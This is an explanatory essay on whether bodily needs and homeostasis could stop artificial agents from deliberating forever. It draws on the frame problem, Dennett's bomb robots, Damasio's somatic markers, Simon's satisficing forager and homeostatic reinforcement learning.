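# Can bodily needs stop an artificial agent from deliberating forever?

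## Three ways an agent can fail to act, and what a bodily value system is

An artificial agent is a computer program or robot that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. Some agents simply react, as a thermostat does when it switches on the heating in a cold room. Others deliberate, which means they predict the likely results of several actions before picking one. Deliberation usually improves the choice, but it takes time, and the reasoning itself often doesn't determine when to stop. Unlike a chess program in a tournament, a robot in a kitchen has no clock to limit its deliberation, and there is always one more thing it could check.

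One proposed remedy comes from animals. An animal that does nothing grows hungry, weakens and eventually dies, so it cannot put off acting indefinitely. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps temperature, energy and similar quantities within a livable range. Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis (2018), in *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots*, describe it as the process that keeps animals alive and lets them adapt quickly, and they want an artificial version to help robots cope with changing environments. Under the broader proposal discussed here, an agent with such needs would have a reason to stop thinking and a standard for telling which outcomes matter.

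### Endless deliberation, deadlock and dithering

Indecision covers at least three separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Endless deliberation is search or reasoning that continues without the agent ever acting. For example, a delivery robot might plan its route, check that the lift is running, check when an engineer last inspected the lift, and then look up the engineer, without ever delivering the parcel. The robot has no rule for when to stop deliberating, so this can happen even when it has no trouble choosing between routes.

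Deadlock is the failure to choose because two options are equally or almost equally attractive. The standard example is Buridan's ass, named after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan. A donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. In *Buridan's Principle* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proved that no mechanism obeying continuous physical laws can guarantee a decision within a fixed time, though failures may be extremely rare.

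A dithering agent makes decisions easily, but it switches between goals so often that it achieves none of them. For example, a thirsty and hungry robot takes a sip of water, which leaves hunger as the larger need, so it walks to the food. After one bite, thirst is the larger need again, and the robot spends the day walking back and forth. *The Impact of Durative State on Action Selection* (Bryson, 2008) attributes dithering to an agent satisfying one need only just enough for another to seem more important, and proposes making drives persist longer.

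These failures can look alike from the outside. Lamport's undecided driver at a railway crossing starts to cross, hesitates, and perhaps switches several times between brake and accelerator. A bystander would call this dithering, but its cause is a near-tie on one question, whether there is time to get across. Bryson's robot has two needs, and every mouthful changes which of them is larger. The difference matters when somebody proposes a cure. Tossing a coin will usually break a tie, but it does nothing for the delivery robot, which does not yet have two options to choose between. Growing hunger might hurry the delivery robot along, but it makes both bales more attractive to the ass at once, and it is not obvious that this helps.

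One failure can also turn into another. An agent facing a near-tie may try to settle it by calculating more precisely, and so spend the most thought on the choice where the outcome matters least.

### The frame problem

Philosophers use the term "frame problem" for the question of why a planner would keep finding things to check. They took the term from a narrower puzzle in artificial intelligence. In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to describe the effects of actions in formal logic. Painting a chair changes its colour but not its position, yet a program that reasons by classical logic cannot conclude that the position stayed the same unless someone has written that in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these extra statements, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties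 require nearly a hundred thousand. Logicians have since found more compact ways to state that things stay the same by default, and this technical problem is more or less solved.

The wide version is the harder problem of how an agent can settle what is relevant without going through everything it knows. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how non-magical systems can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context.

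The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot called R1, whose only task is to fend for itself, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 finds the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew that, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

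So the designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has begun a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. Their next model, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb goes off again while R2D1 is still outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

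R2D1's failure shows that an agent can't avoid checking everything by sorting the relevant from the irrelevant one item at a time, because the sorting is itself a check of everything. Dennett wants a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", but offers no design for one. A programmer can't list the relevant facts in advance either, since they change with the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that lifts a cup out of a cupboard. If the robot is making tea, the relevant fact is that the cup can now go under the teapot; if it is cleaning the cupboard, the patch of shelf the cup was standing on is relevant instead. A separate list for each context doesn't solve the problem, because the robot must still recognise which context it is in, and that also takes a judgement of relevance. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this problem "Hamlet's problem: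 when to stop thinking".

Fodor assumed that a rational thinker uses all the relevant evidence it has. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply that nobody does this and nobody should want to. Someone cooking for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and settles on osso bucco, without reviewing years of further evidence about her tastes. On their account, thinking takes effort as well as bringing benefits, and several lines of thought are always competing for the same mind, so it should pursue the one with the most expected benefit for the effort. They admit that this rough method will sometimes end a promising line of thought too early.

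In Dennett's story, the battery in the room with the bomb is the robots' own energy supply, yet two of the three robots still think for too long. These robots are invented and prove nothing about real ones, but the case shows that having something to lose is not enough to stop an agent from deliberating. R1D1 has the battery as a goal, to be reached at the end of a plan. Nothing in the story suggests that any quantity inside R1D1 changes as the minutes pass, or that the approaching loss influences which deduction comes next. Anyone who thinks a body would have saved R1D1 must mean a body with a need that grows during the thinking and influences it.

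### A robot with a battery

Suppose a robot has a battery gauge that runs from 0 to 100, and its charge falls by 0.1 points every second.

The charge is a **homeostatic variable**, an internal quantity that the agent must keep within a range. Its **set point** is the preferred value, say 90. Its **viability limit** is the value beyond which the agent stops functioning, say 10, where the motors cut out. **Metabolic decay** is the steady fall of the variable when the agent does nothing to restore it, here 0.1 points a second. A robot that starts at its set point therefore has (90 − 10) ÷ 0.1 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to think and reach a charger.

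The **deficit** is the distance between the variable and its set point. After *t* seconds of idleness it is 0.1 × *t*, so it reaches 6 points after one minute and 12 after two. A **drive** is a number that grows with the agent's deficits and measures how pressing its needs are. The designer chooses how it grows. If the drive equals the deficit, each minute of delay adds the same amount to it. If it equals the square of the deficit, it is 36 after one minute and 144 after two, so the second minute adds three times as much as the first.

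Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, put a scheme of this sort into a small humanoid robot. The robot had two variables, energy and hydration, each with a lower limit of 0 and a set point of 100. It restored them by finding red and green plastic balls that stood for food and drink. Each variable's deficit, its distance below the set point, grew by 0.1 every quarter of a second. With both deficits starting at 20, the robot would "die" after 3 minutes and 20 seconds unless it had found both kinds of ball. Each bite reduced a deficit by 10 points, enough to offset 25 seconds of growth.

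To choose between eating and drinking, the robot computed a motivation for each:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The cue is the apparent size of the largest suitable ball in view, and α sets its weight. Because the deficit multiplies the cue, food in plain sight adds a lot to the motivation of a robot that is short of energy and nothing to that of a robot with a full store.

That is a simple example of a **bodily value system**, a mechanism that ranks outcomes by their effect on the agent's homeostatic variables. Both of the robot's needs were numbers in a program. It wandered, looked around, approached and ate, and it chose which need to serve by comparing numbers. It had no deduction engine like R1D1's that might have kept running, so we cannot learn from its success or failure at staying alive whether a need would stop one.

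### Where the term "value system" comes from

The phrase predates these robots and belongs to the theory of neuronal group selection, which the biologist Gerald Edelman first proposed in 1978. In *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman (1993) argues that development produces a large and varied stock of neural circuits, and that experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others, somewhat as natural selection works on a varied population. He rejects the idea that the brain is a computer following instructions about a world already sorted into objects and events.

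The value system supplies the criterion for selection. Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, give the example of an infant-like system learning to reach. Its value system becomes active when the hand comes near the target, and the resulting signal strengthens whatever connections took part in the movement. Because the signal carries no instructions for moving the arm, the same value system can serve arms of different lengths. Evolution is supposed to have fixed the criterion beforehand. In the NPQ interview *Neural Darwinism*, Edelman said that survival through natural selection strongly influences the brain's value systems.

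Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier brought the idea into robotics with their book *Understanding Intelligence*. They argued that an autonomous agent must have some means of judging what is good for it. Rohde and Di Paolo report that Pfeifer and Scheier also saw a trade-off, since a very specific value system makes behaviour rigid, while a very general one does not constrain it enough. For the battery robot, "go to the charger beside the door" stops working once someone moves the charger. The more general "stay in working order" is right in every situation but gives the robot almost no help in choosing between two corridors.

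Not every value system is bodily. Edelman's example rewards a hand for being near an object, and Merrick (2010) compared several that make a robot explore, including one that favours novelty. A bodily value system specifies the result (the charge must go up) but leaves the planner to work out the means. This compromise has some appeal, and *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems* takes roughly this approach, proposing a general-purpose value system based on homeostasis and testing it with a simulated forager whose food may be nourishing or poisonous. But the planner can still run into R1D1's problem. R1D1 could easily have ranked a saved battery above a destroyed one, but it had trouble choosing what to deduce.

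An experiment by Rohde and Di Paolo raises the further worry that an internal value signal may not be independent of the behaviour it evaluates. They used simulated evolution to produce a two-wheeled agent that drove towards lights and also gave a running estimate of how well it was doing. In the agent they analysed, the estimate closely tracked the true distance to the light, but it followed a crude rule. Light on the left sensor alone counted as good, while light on the right alone or no light at all counted as bad. The rule worked because this agent always ended up circling the light with its left side towards it. The experimenters then let the estimate alone guide further changes to the connections between sensors and motors. The agent soon became worse at seeking light, and after fifty generations it was steering away from it. Its value system still rewarded a lit left sensor, which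 no longer had much to do with success. This is slender evidence, since it comes from a single simulated agent.

### One question in two parts

We need to ask both whether a bodily need ends an agent's deliberation and whether the resulting action is sensible. R1D1 never stops deliberating. R1 acts at once, but it wheels the bomb out along with the battery. A robot that lunged at the nearest object whenever its charge ran low would do no better than R1.

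There are three competing answers. The first is that bodily needs, and the feelings that go with them in animals, both penalize delay and mark out a few outcomes as worth thinking about. The second is that a penalty for delay is enough, so an agent can do without a body if it weighs the value of more thought against the time it takes, much as Sperber and Wilson recommend. The third is that only a body that can really die has needs, and a falling number in a program is just another of the designer's rules. The psychologist Julie Rutkowska, whom Rohde and Di Paolo quote, raised a similar doubt when she asked whether a built-in value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine".

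## The case from emotion: feeling narrows what an agent considers

The first answer, that bodily needs and feelings can end deliberation, grew out of work on emotion. In *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions settle what a reasoner pays attention to, and that logic cannot. He rejected the old view that emotion only disturbs good reasoning.

### What logic leaves open

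De Sousa starts from the trap that caught R2D1, which had to examine every conclusion to find out which ones it could ignore. Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, compares this with the paradox in Plato's *Meno*, where learning something new seems impossible because a person who did not already know it would not recognise it. Valid reasoning guarantees that a conclusion follows from what the agent believes, but not that it was worth drawing. For example, R1D1's proof about the colour of the walls was presumably valid but irrelevant to its task.

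According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion, an agent could pursue a virtually infinite number of goals, by a far larger number of strategies, each with endless consequences. The agent can't check them all, so something has to eliminate nearly all of them before it spends time on them. The entry suggests that people may manage this better than machines because people have emotions.

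The entry's example is Othello. Iago makes him jealous by steering his attention to his wife's friendship with Cassio and to a lost handkerchief, then lets him draw the inferences himself. Jealousy makes Othello dwell on facts he might have passed over, and without any new evidence from it, he finds conclusions compelling that would not have occurred to him before. Those conclusions are false, and he kills his wife. An emotion can therefore narrow a person's thinking enough to make it manageable and still lead to a terrible act.

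De Sousa used an idea from the study of perception to explain how a feeling could pick out some facts without the agent first inspecting the rest. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them. Philosophers call a visual process like this informationally encapsulated, meaning that it runs without drawing on the agent's wider knowledge. De Sousa proposed that emotions temporarily imitate this. A walker who sees a snake on the path jumps back in fear without reviewing what she has read about snakes, so she doesn't have to search everything she knows before acting.

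Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, accepts that emotions narrow what an agent considers but doesn't think they need encapsulation to do so. Because emotions feel good or bad, they present what they are about as good or bad. That is enough to make some facts stand out, and it works just as well for a slow fear that depends on knowledge, such as the fear of someone who has just understood a medical report. Encapsulation makes the reaction faster and less effortful. It also prevents other beliefs from overruling the reaction, which is helpful or harmful depending on whether the reaction is right.

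Majeed applies the point to Dennett's bomb. A robot trying to get away in time would probably need to remember the escape routes and that bombs are hard to defuse, so a fear sealed off from its knowledge would serve it badly. This makes the engineering harder. A sealed-off alarm, such as a smoke detector, is easy to build, but an alarm that draws on relevant knowledge needs some way to find it without going through everything else the robot knows.

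### Gut feelings as a first cut

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed a mechanism in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He gives the example of a business owner who could meet a valuable new client, but the client is the archenemy of the owner's best friend. A purely logical owner would estimate the profit at various future dates, estimate the cost of losing the friend and how it changes over time, and put everything on a common scale. Damasio doubts that anyone's memory could hold so many intermediate results. The owner would take far too long, or lose track and never decide.

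Damasio thinks gut feelings can shorten the list of options before any calculation starts. Suppose the owner once betrayed a friend for money and felt wretched afterwards. The brain links that kind of choice to the unpleasant state of the body that followed. When the owner now imagines the friend finding out about the meeting, a trace of that state returns as a gut feeling, which Damasio calls a **somatic marker**, from the Greek word for body. A bad feeling makes the owner reject the option at once or look harder at its dangers, while a good feeling draws the owner towards it. Cost-benefit analysis can still follow on the shorter list. Comparing each of ten options with every other takes 45 comparisons. If gut feelings remove eight of the options, one comparison remains.

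Markers can also favour unpleasant choices. Damasio describes the staff of a failing company who accept lower pay and longer hours because the thought of saving the business feels good. This matters for whether an agent acts sensibly, since one that avoided every immediate discomfort would miss later benefits, such as those of dental treatment.

Damasio's hypothesis is more modest than some later uses of it. "Somatic markers do not deliberate for us," he writes. He limits his claim to personal and social decisions, where he has evidence, though he suspects that similar signals help with engineering and mathematics. The hypothesis was influential, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that most emotion theorists, following de Sousa and Damasio, now hold that emotions have an important function.

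Where the markers come from matters for an artificial agent. People learn most of them, but Damasio thinks the learning builds on innate preferences that serve survival by ending unpleasant bodily states and restoring balanced ones. The markers therefore form a value system that is based in the body and greatly extended by learning. For example, a child who at first prefers warmth and food comes to feel uneasy about betraying a friend after years of praise and punishment.

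Damasio also allows for a shortcut that makes the body less important. With experience, the brain can skip the racing heart and tight stomach. The regions that would have triggered them instead prompt the sensory cortex to behave as if the body had changed. He leaves open how often people use this "as if" route. If it works well, a robot might not need any bodily change when it chooses. Stored data on how past outcomes affected its homeostatic variables could be enough.

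### Half an hour over two dates

The best-known evidence is Damasio's story about an unnamed patient. The man had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, which Damasio considers critical for acquiring somatic markers. He drove to the laboratory one winter day after freezing rain. On the way he saw a woman ahead of him skid, panic, brake and slide into a ditch. He then crossed the same patch of ice calmly, following the proper procedure, and later described it all without emotion.

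The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The patient took out his appointment book and, for most of half an hour, listed reasons for and against each date. He considered his other engagements, how close each date was to them, and the possible weather. Eventually the several investigators who were watching told him to come on the second date. He said "That's fine", put the book away and left.

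This looks like endless deliberation in a person with good intelligence and memory, and it gives the argument from emotion much of its force. The choice also looks like a near-tie, since neither date was much better than the other.

Damasio explains that a healthy person in the patient's place would have pictured the wasted time and felt bad about it, or pictured the bored listeners and felt embarrassed. That person would then have tossed a coin or asked the doctor to choose. These feelings are about the harm of continuing to deliberate, rather than about which date is better. On this reading, the damage removed a signal that more thought was no longer worthwhile. The story therefore supports the view that a deliberating agent must count the time it uses as a loss about as well as it supports the view that the agent needs emotion. Feeling may be how the human brain registers that loss.

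The story is also limited as evidence because it concerns one conversation with one man. The investigators ended that conversation, so nobody knows when he would have stopped. He could stop thinking in other situations, since he drove across the ice without hesitating. A plausible reason for the difference is that he knew the correct procedure for driving on ice, but no such procedure exists for choosing between two equally convenient days.

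The drive also shows that feeling can make things worse. The woman who braked acted quickly and wrongly, and Damasio says most people would have had to suppress the same impulse. Similarly, he says an airline pilot landing in bad weather must not let fear disturb his attention to the details, but needs a sense of responsibility for the passengers to keep the larger goal in mind. So whether a feeling helps depends on what it is attached to. A designer who copied the mechanism would also have to attach feelings to the right things, and the hypothesis offers little guidance on how to do that.

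### From the frame problem to a search problem

In 2002 the philosopher Dylan Evans named the idea shared by de Sousa and Damasio the search hypothesis of emotion. He also called the frame problem a red herring in this debate. McCarthy and Hayes's puzzle only loosely resembles the worry about relevance, and philosophers use the name "frame problem" for several different worries. Ransom explains in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* that Evans dropped the term to avoid arguing over what it means, and instead asked the narrower question of how an agent limits the number of consequences it considers for each action.

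Suppose an agent has five possible actions, each action has ten consequences, and each of those has ten more. Looking two steps ahead then means considering 5 × (10 + 100) = 550 consequences. If something restricts the agent to three at each step, the number falls to 5 × (3 + 9) = 60. Evans hypothesizes that emotion provides this restriction in people. The hypothesis describes what emotions typically do. Majeed notes in *Does Modularity Undermine the Pro-Emotion Consensus?* that testing it also requires a theory of what emotions are, and its supporters disagree on that. De Sousa treats emotions as something like perceptions of value, while Damasio treats them as mental evaluations together with the responses they cause in the body and brain.

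In *One theory to fit them all*, Hanoch (2005) accepts most of Evans's analysis but questions whether a single search theory can cover every emotion. Damasio's own descriptions of elation and sadness support this doubt. He writes that elation speeds up the flow of mental images and produces richer associations, sometimes including too much, so an elated agent would search more widely. Sadness does narrow thought, but by holding attention on the same few images, and it also inhibits movement. A sad agent might therefore consider very little and still not act. Fear of an oncoming car fits the search hypothesis much better than elation or sadness does.

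Hanoch also asks whether Evans should have spoken of feeling rather than emotion. In everyday use, fear includes a pounding heart, an urge to escape and a conscious experience of being afraid, and any of these might limit the search. Which of them does so matters for machines, because a program could have an unconscious signal today, but nobody knows how to build conscious experience.

Work on fear suggests that these components can occur separately. In *The New LeDoux*, Majeed discusses the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whom many readers credited with finding the source of fear in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. LeDoux now thinks they misread him. He studied circuits that detect threats and trigger defensive reactions, and he believes other circuits produce the felt fear. People sometimes react defensively to a threat they have not consciously noticed, without feeling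 afraid, and patients with amygdala damage can feel fear without the normal bodily reactions. This does not show which component narrows a search, but it means an engineer could copy the defensive circuit without having to copy the experience.

Ransom's objection is more fundamental. She accepts that emotions plausibly help an agent that already knows what situation it is in, but the feeling attached to a thing depends on the situation. A knife is welcome when someone is making supper and frightening when a stranger is holding it. Darwin observed that neither soup nor a beard is disgusting, but soup in a beard is. A brain that stores several markers for knives must work out the context before it can retrieve the right one, so the marker cannot identify the context. Markers would therefore not help the robot with the cup, which had to know whether it was making tea or cleaning the cupboard.

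There are exceptions, such as a rabbit that runs when it sees a hawk, whatever it was doing before. Ransom replies that few things have such a fixed meaning for people, and that the rabbit's flight is more like a reflex than reasoning. But a reflex can still end deliberation. An agent that drops everything when its battery reaches a critical level has at least stopped deliberating. Her objection is strongest against the hope that emotion will also make the resulting action intelligent. Majeed thinks a quick emotional mechanism can learn from its surroundings and so respond to context. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the mechanism learns which features of a situation matter.

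### What the experiments measured

Damasio's group began testing the somatic marker hypothesis by measuring sweat. When an emotion changes the state of the body, the sweat glands release slightly more fluid, usually too little for the person to notice. The fluid helps the skin conduct electricity, so electrodes carrying a weak current can detect the change, which is called the skin conductance response. Damasio chose this response because it is painless, reliable and easy to produce.

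The hypothesis became famous through a card game now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks. Two pay large sums but impose penalties that outweigh them, while the other two pay less but leave the player better off in the long run. Healthy players gradually came to prefer the lower-paying decks, but patients with ventromedial damage tended to keep returning to the losing ones. Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a losing deck, and the patients did not.

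These results fit the idea that a bodily warning steers people away from bad choices, but the sweating does not prove it. A player might be nervous because they have already worked out that a deck loses money, in which case the feeling would follow from the judgement instead of guiding it.

A more serious problem for the present question is that the game records only which deck a player chooses. A patient who takes another card from a losing deck has still made a choice, though a bad one, so he resembles R1 more than R1D1. Preferring the losing decks doesn't imply that the patients took longer over each card or considered more possibilities. Decision times, or counts of the facts a patient consults, would be much more direct evidence about endless deliberation.

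Majeed, following the philosophers Stefan Linquist and Jordan Bartol, reports that Damasio stressed both the speed and the accuracy of decisions in 1996, but that his 2005 paper with Antoine Bechara left out speed and concentrated on accuracy. Damasio's writings are also inconsistent about whether a person needs emotion to decide at all or only to decide well. Someone who cites him to show that a feeling agent will not think forever is relying on the part of Damasio's hypothesis about speed, which later received less emphasis.

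Linquist and Bartol pointed out that "the" somatic marker hypothesis is really several. Ransom sets out five stages at which a marker might act:

| Stage of a decision | What a marker would do |
|---|---|
| Noticing that a decision is needed | Alert the agent |
| Generating options | Energise attention and memory so that options come to mind |
| Deliberating | Pick out relevant factors, or limit the time and energy spent |
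| Valuing and ranking | Count for or against each option |
| Acting | Supply the drive to carry out the choice |

Only the limit on time and energy in the third row directly answers the worry about endless deliberation, so even good evidence for another row could leave that worry unanswered. Majeed reports that Linquist and Bartol used empirical evidence to challenge the claim that emotion shapes how people generate options and deliberate about them. They found that the evidence better supports a role for emotion in the first and last stages, when a person notices that a decision is needed and when they carry it out.

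That result is a problem for the search hypothesis, and Majeed concedes that the claim about selecting options "arguably doesn't stand up to empirical scrutiny". Most of the criticism he lists concerns Damasio's version, so de Sousa's may have escaped partly because fewer people have examined it. The result does less damage to the broader hope for artificial agents. A planner also fails to deliver the parcel if it never detects that it is time to decide, or if it reaches a conclusion and does not act on it. If emotion acts mainly at the start and end of a decision, an artificial version might work better by interrupting the agent when it is time to decide and pushing it to act on its conclusion than by filtering its thoughts.

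The evidence that the patients choose badly is considerably stronger than the evidence that they deliberate too long. The man with the appointment book did deliberate too long, and Ransom describes patients who could not make wise practical decisions about their own lives, or sometimes any decisions. But the patients in the card game kept acting, and did so against their own interests.

### Machines with something to lose

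So far the argument has been about people. Man and Damasio (2019) extended it to robots in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. A chess program's goal belongs to its programmers, whereas a living thing has its own aim of staying alive, and its other aims can grow out of that. They propose giving machines a similar aim by making them regulate their own condition, with feelings, or something equivalent, to represent how well that is going.

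The robot would have to be vulnerable for this to work. Tom Siegfried explains in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* that a metal robot has little reason to register a paper cut. A soft robot with embedded electronic sensors could detect a tear in its skin that threatened the parts underneath, and start a repair. Deep learning, in which layers of simple computing units learn to find patterns, would connect these internal signals with what the robot sees and hears. The robot might learn, for example, that a certain kind of sharp edge tends to come before a tear.

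In the terms used for the battery robot, the soundness of the skin is a homeostatic variable, and a hole that exposes the motors marks its viability limit. The new element is that the robot would learn what to avoid instead of being given a list. Man and Damasio write that its "goals and values would be organically discovered", and they hope that a robot concerned with its survival would find solutions its designers had not thought of. They recognise that a self-protecting robot might endanger people, and suggest that it should also have access to other creatures' feelings and respond to them with empathy.

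This proposal for a class of machines contains no measurements of a robot that decided sooner because it was vulnerable, but it does offer an answer in principle to R1D1's difficulty. A robot that had learned to associate bombs with damage might have attended to the bomb on the wagon before the colour of the walls. But a vulnerable robot could also find more to think about, because every sharp edge in the room would be a possible danger and a cautious planner might check them all. Whether vulnerability shortens deliberation depends on whether danger signals remove possibilities from consideration or merely add new ones.

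### Between an emotion and an empty stomach

Man and Damasio treat evidence about feelings as if it were evidence about homeostasis. The two are related, since on Damasio's account learned feelings develop from bodily preferences. But even if emotion narrows a search, it does not follow that metabolic need does.

The patient with the appointment book suggests that having needs is not enough without a connection between those needs and the process of deliberation. His body was using up energy all the time he was talking. Damasio attributes hunger to the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that detects falling blood sugar, and the reported damage was elsewhere. As far as the story goes, the man had the same homeostatic variables, metabolic decay and viability limit as the battery robot, yet he spent most of half an hour on two dates. He seems to have lacked that connection. Half an hour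 is a short time for a well-fed man, though, so this does not prove that he would have kept talking if he had been severely hungry.

Damasio uses hunger as an example of a process that is not reasoning. Blood sugar falls, cells in the hypothalamus respond, and the person becomes hungry without comparing options. He describes bumblebees similarly. After as few as three visits, a bee comes to favour flowers of a colour that has given it nectar. The value of food guides the bee's choices very efficiently, with only a modest nervous system, but the bee seems to have no long deliberation to cut short.

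Hunger may even widen the range of acceptable options. McCullough (2021), in *Hunger*, quotes the biblical proverb that to a hungry soul "any bitter thing is sweet", and explains that hungry people lower their standards for food. A man who would normally consider three dishes on a menu might be happy with all twenty when hungry. If he insists on comparing every acceptable dish, he then has more to compare.

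The diner has less to do if he takes the first acceptable dish he finds. Suppose dishes vary evenly in quality from 0 to 10 and he reads the menu in random order. If he wants at least an 8, one dish in five will satisfy him, and he will read about five descriptions before he orders. If hunger lowers his standard to 5, half the dishes will satisfy him, and he will read about two. Hunger shortens this kind of search but lengthens the other, so its effect depends on the agent's stopping rule.

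The proverb is also about food, and there is no obvious reason why hunger should make anyone less particular about appointments. A hungry patient might well have closed his book sooner to get to lunch. But hunger would then have made each further minute of discussion less worthwhile without helping him decide which date to choose.

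## The case from metabolism: how a store that runs down limits search

An agent that lives on a store of energy has limited time to act. If it also has only one need, it can survive with very little thought. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, worked this out in his 1956 paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*. Economists at the time usually assumed that a rational chooser compares every option and takes the best. Simon wanted to know how much simpler a creature could be and still survive.

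### A forager with one need

Simon's organism lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few randomly scattered branch points. It can see a few moves ahead. When it is hungry, it takes any path until it sees food, then goes there and eats. At other times it can rest. It has no utility function (a scale that gives every possible outcome a value) and only has to tell whether food is present.

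Four quantities determine whether it survives. The share of branch points with food is *p*, and the number of paths leading on from each point is *d*. The organism can see *v* moves ahead and can make *H* moves between meals before it starves. Each move brings *d*^*v* new points into view at the edge of its sight. Since it needs *v* moves to reach any food it spots there, it has *H* − *v* moves in which to look. The chance that it starves before its next meal is therefore

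(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*) × *d*^*v*)

Simon worked through an example in which one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, and the organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to find food. Each move reveals 10³ = 1,000 new points, so about one move in ten reveals food. Simon put the chance of starving at about one in 10,000, though more exact arithmetic gives about one in 22,000. An organism that picks its paths at random therefore nearly always eats in time, even though food is very rare.

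This organism doesn't deliberate, but we can use the formula to calculate how much deliberating would raise its risk of starving. Suppose it stood still and thought, using energy as fast as it does when it walks. If it thought for as long as 50 moves would take, it would have 50 moves left for looking, and its chance of starving would rise to about one in 150. If it thought for 90 moves, the chance would be 37%. The first 50 moves' worth of thought adds less than one percentage point to the risk, and the next 40 add 36 points. When a store runs down, thinking adds little risk at first and much more later, so an agent that keeps track of its store has a reason to stop thinking at some point.

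The same formula shows when thinking would be worth the energy. If those 50 moves' worth of thought let the organism see four moves ahead instead of three, each later move would reveal 10,000 new points, and its chance of starving would be far below one in a billion. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement are important when food is rare. Simon's formula assumes that every move reveals new ground, which requires fairly direct movement because a forager that doubles back sees the same places again.

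Simon knew he was describing something an engineer could build. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, points out that in his 1956 paper Simon acknowledged a likeness to the robots of Grey Walter. Walter, a neurophysiologist, built small wheeled machines that steered by light and could return to a hutch to recharge.

### Settling for good enough

*A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953) had already described the stopping rule that such a creature needs. In its example, a man selling his house must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, and he takes the first one that reaches his standard, say $15,000. Simon later named this rule "satisficing".

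The rule can fail, because nobody may ever offer $15,000. Simon's remedy is to let the seller's aspiration level, the least he will accept, fall when good offers are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. But Simon also allows that a searcher may instead keep the same standard and consider more options. He thinks more persistent organisms rely more on this second response, but only lowering the standard reliably shortens a search.

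A year after the 1956 paper, Simon turned its model into a short story called "The Apple", which he reprints in his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991). A man named Hugo lives alone in a castle with innumerable rooms, a few of which contain a table laid with food. Through the glass doors he can see five or six rooms ahead. At first he behaves like the forager. When he is hungry he looks through each door in turn, and if he sees no table he walks on and looks again. This takes about three hours a day, and he spends the rest sleeping, eating and looking at the murals.

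Then Hugo develops tastes. He prefers white bread and olives, and later he also wants rooms with attractive murals and starts keeping notes on which colours lead to which foods. Eventually he sits at breakfast calculating whether it is a good day for peach pie or he should hold out for strawberries. Some of his plans would require a week without meals. He walks twenty or thirty miles a day, loses weight and nearly collapses.

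Hunger still ends some of Hugo's searches when they go on too long. On one occasion he rejects four tables, becomes famished, and three hours later eats at a fifth that is no better. But he does his worst planning at breakfast, with a meal in front of him, because hunger has much less influence on an agent that plans while its store is full. Hugo recovers when failure lowers his ambitions, an example of Simon's falling aspiration level. The story illustrates a theory and is not evidence for it, but it shows that the same body can support either a very simple life or an endlessly complicated one, depending on what else the agent wants.

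In a 1962 paper, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot, the "fungus eater", that resembles Simon's creature but also has a job. It collects uranium ore on a distant planet and runs on the wild fungi that grow there. If it looked for food when hungry and rested otherwise, it would collect no ore, but it can't ignore the fungi either. It needs some way to decide when a patch of ore is worth more than a patch of fungus, and Simon's forager has no scale for comparing them.

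### Reward as a fall in drive

Reinforcement learning supplies such a scale. In this method, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number and the programmer normally decides what earns it. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that this leaves a gap when scientists use the method to explain animals, because nothing in nature awards points as a video game does. An animal that eats an apple gets only the taste, and must work out for itself what the apple is worth. They call this the reward paradox.

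The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a solution, which they set out at length in 2014 and which goes by the name of homeostatic reinforcement learning. The reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the agent's drive:

*r* = *D*(*t*) − *D*(*t* + 1)

Here *D*(*t*) is the drive before the event and *D*(*t* + 1) is the drive after it. Suppose the battery robot's drive is the square of its deficit. If it is 5 points short and gains 2 points of charge, its drive falls from 25 to 9 and the reward is 16. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that food can also earn a negative reward, because an animal that eats when already full moves away from its set point and its drive rises. Juechems and Summerfield mention a practical consequence in the laboratory, where a monkey that works for drinks eventually stops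 being thirsty enough to work, and the researcher ends the session.

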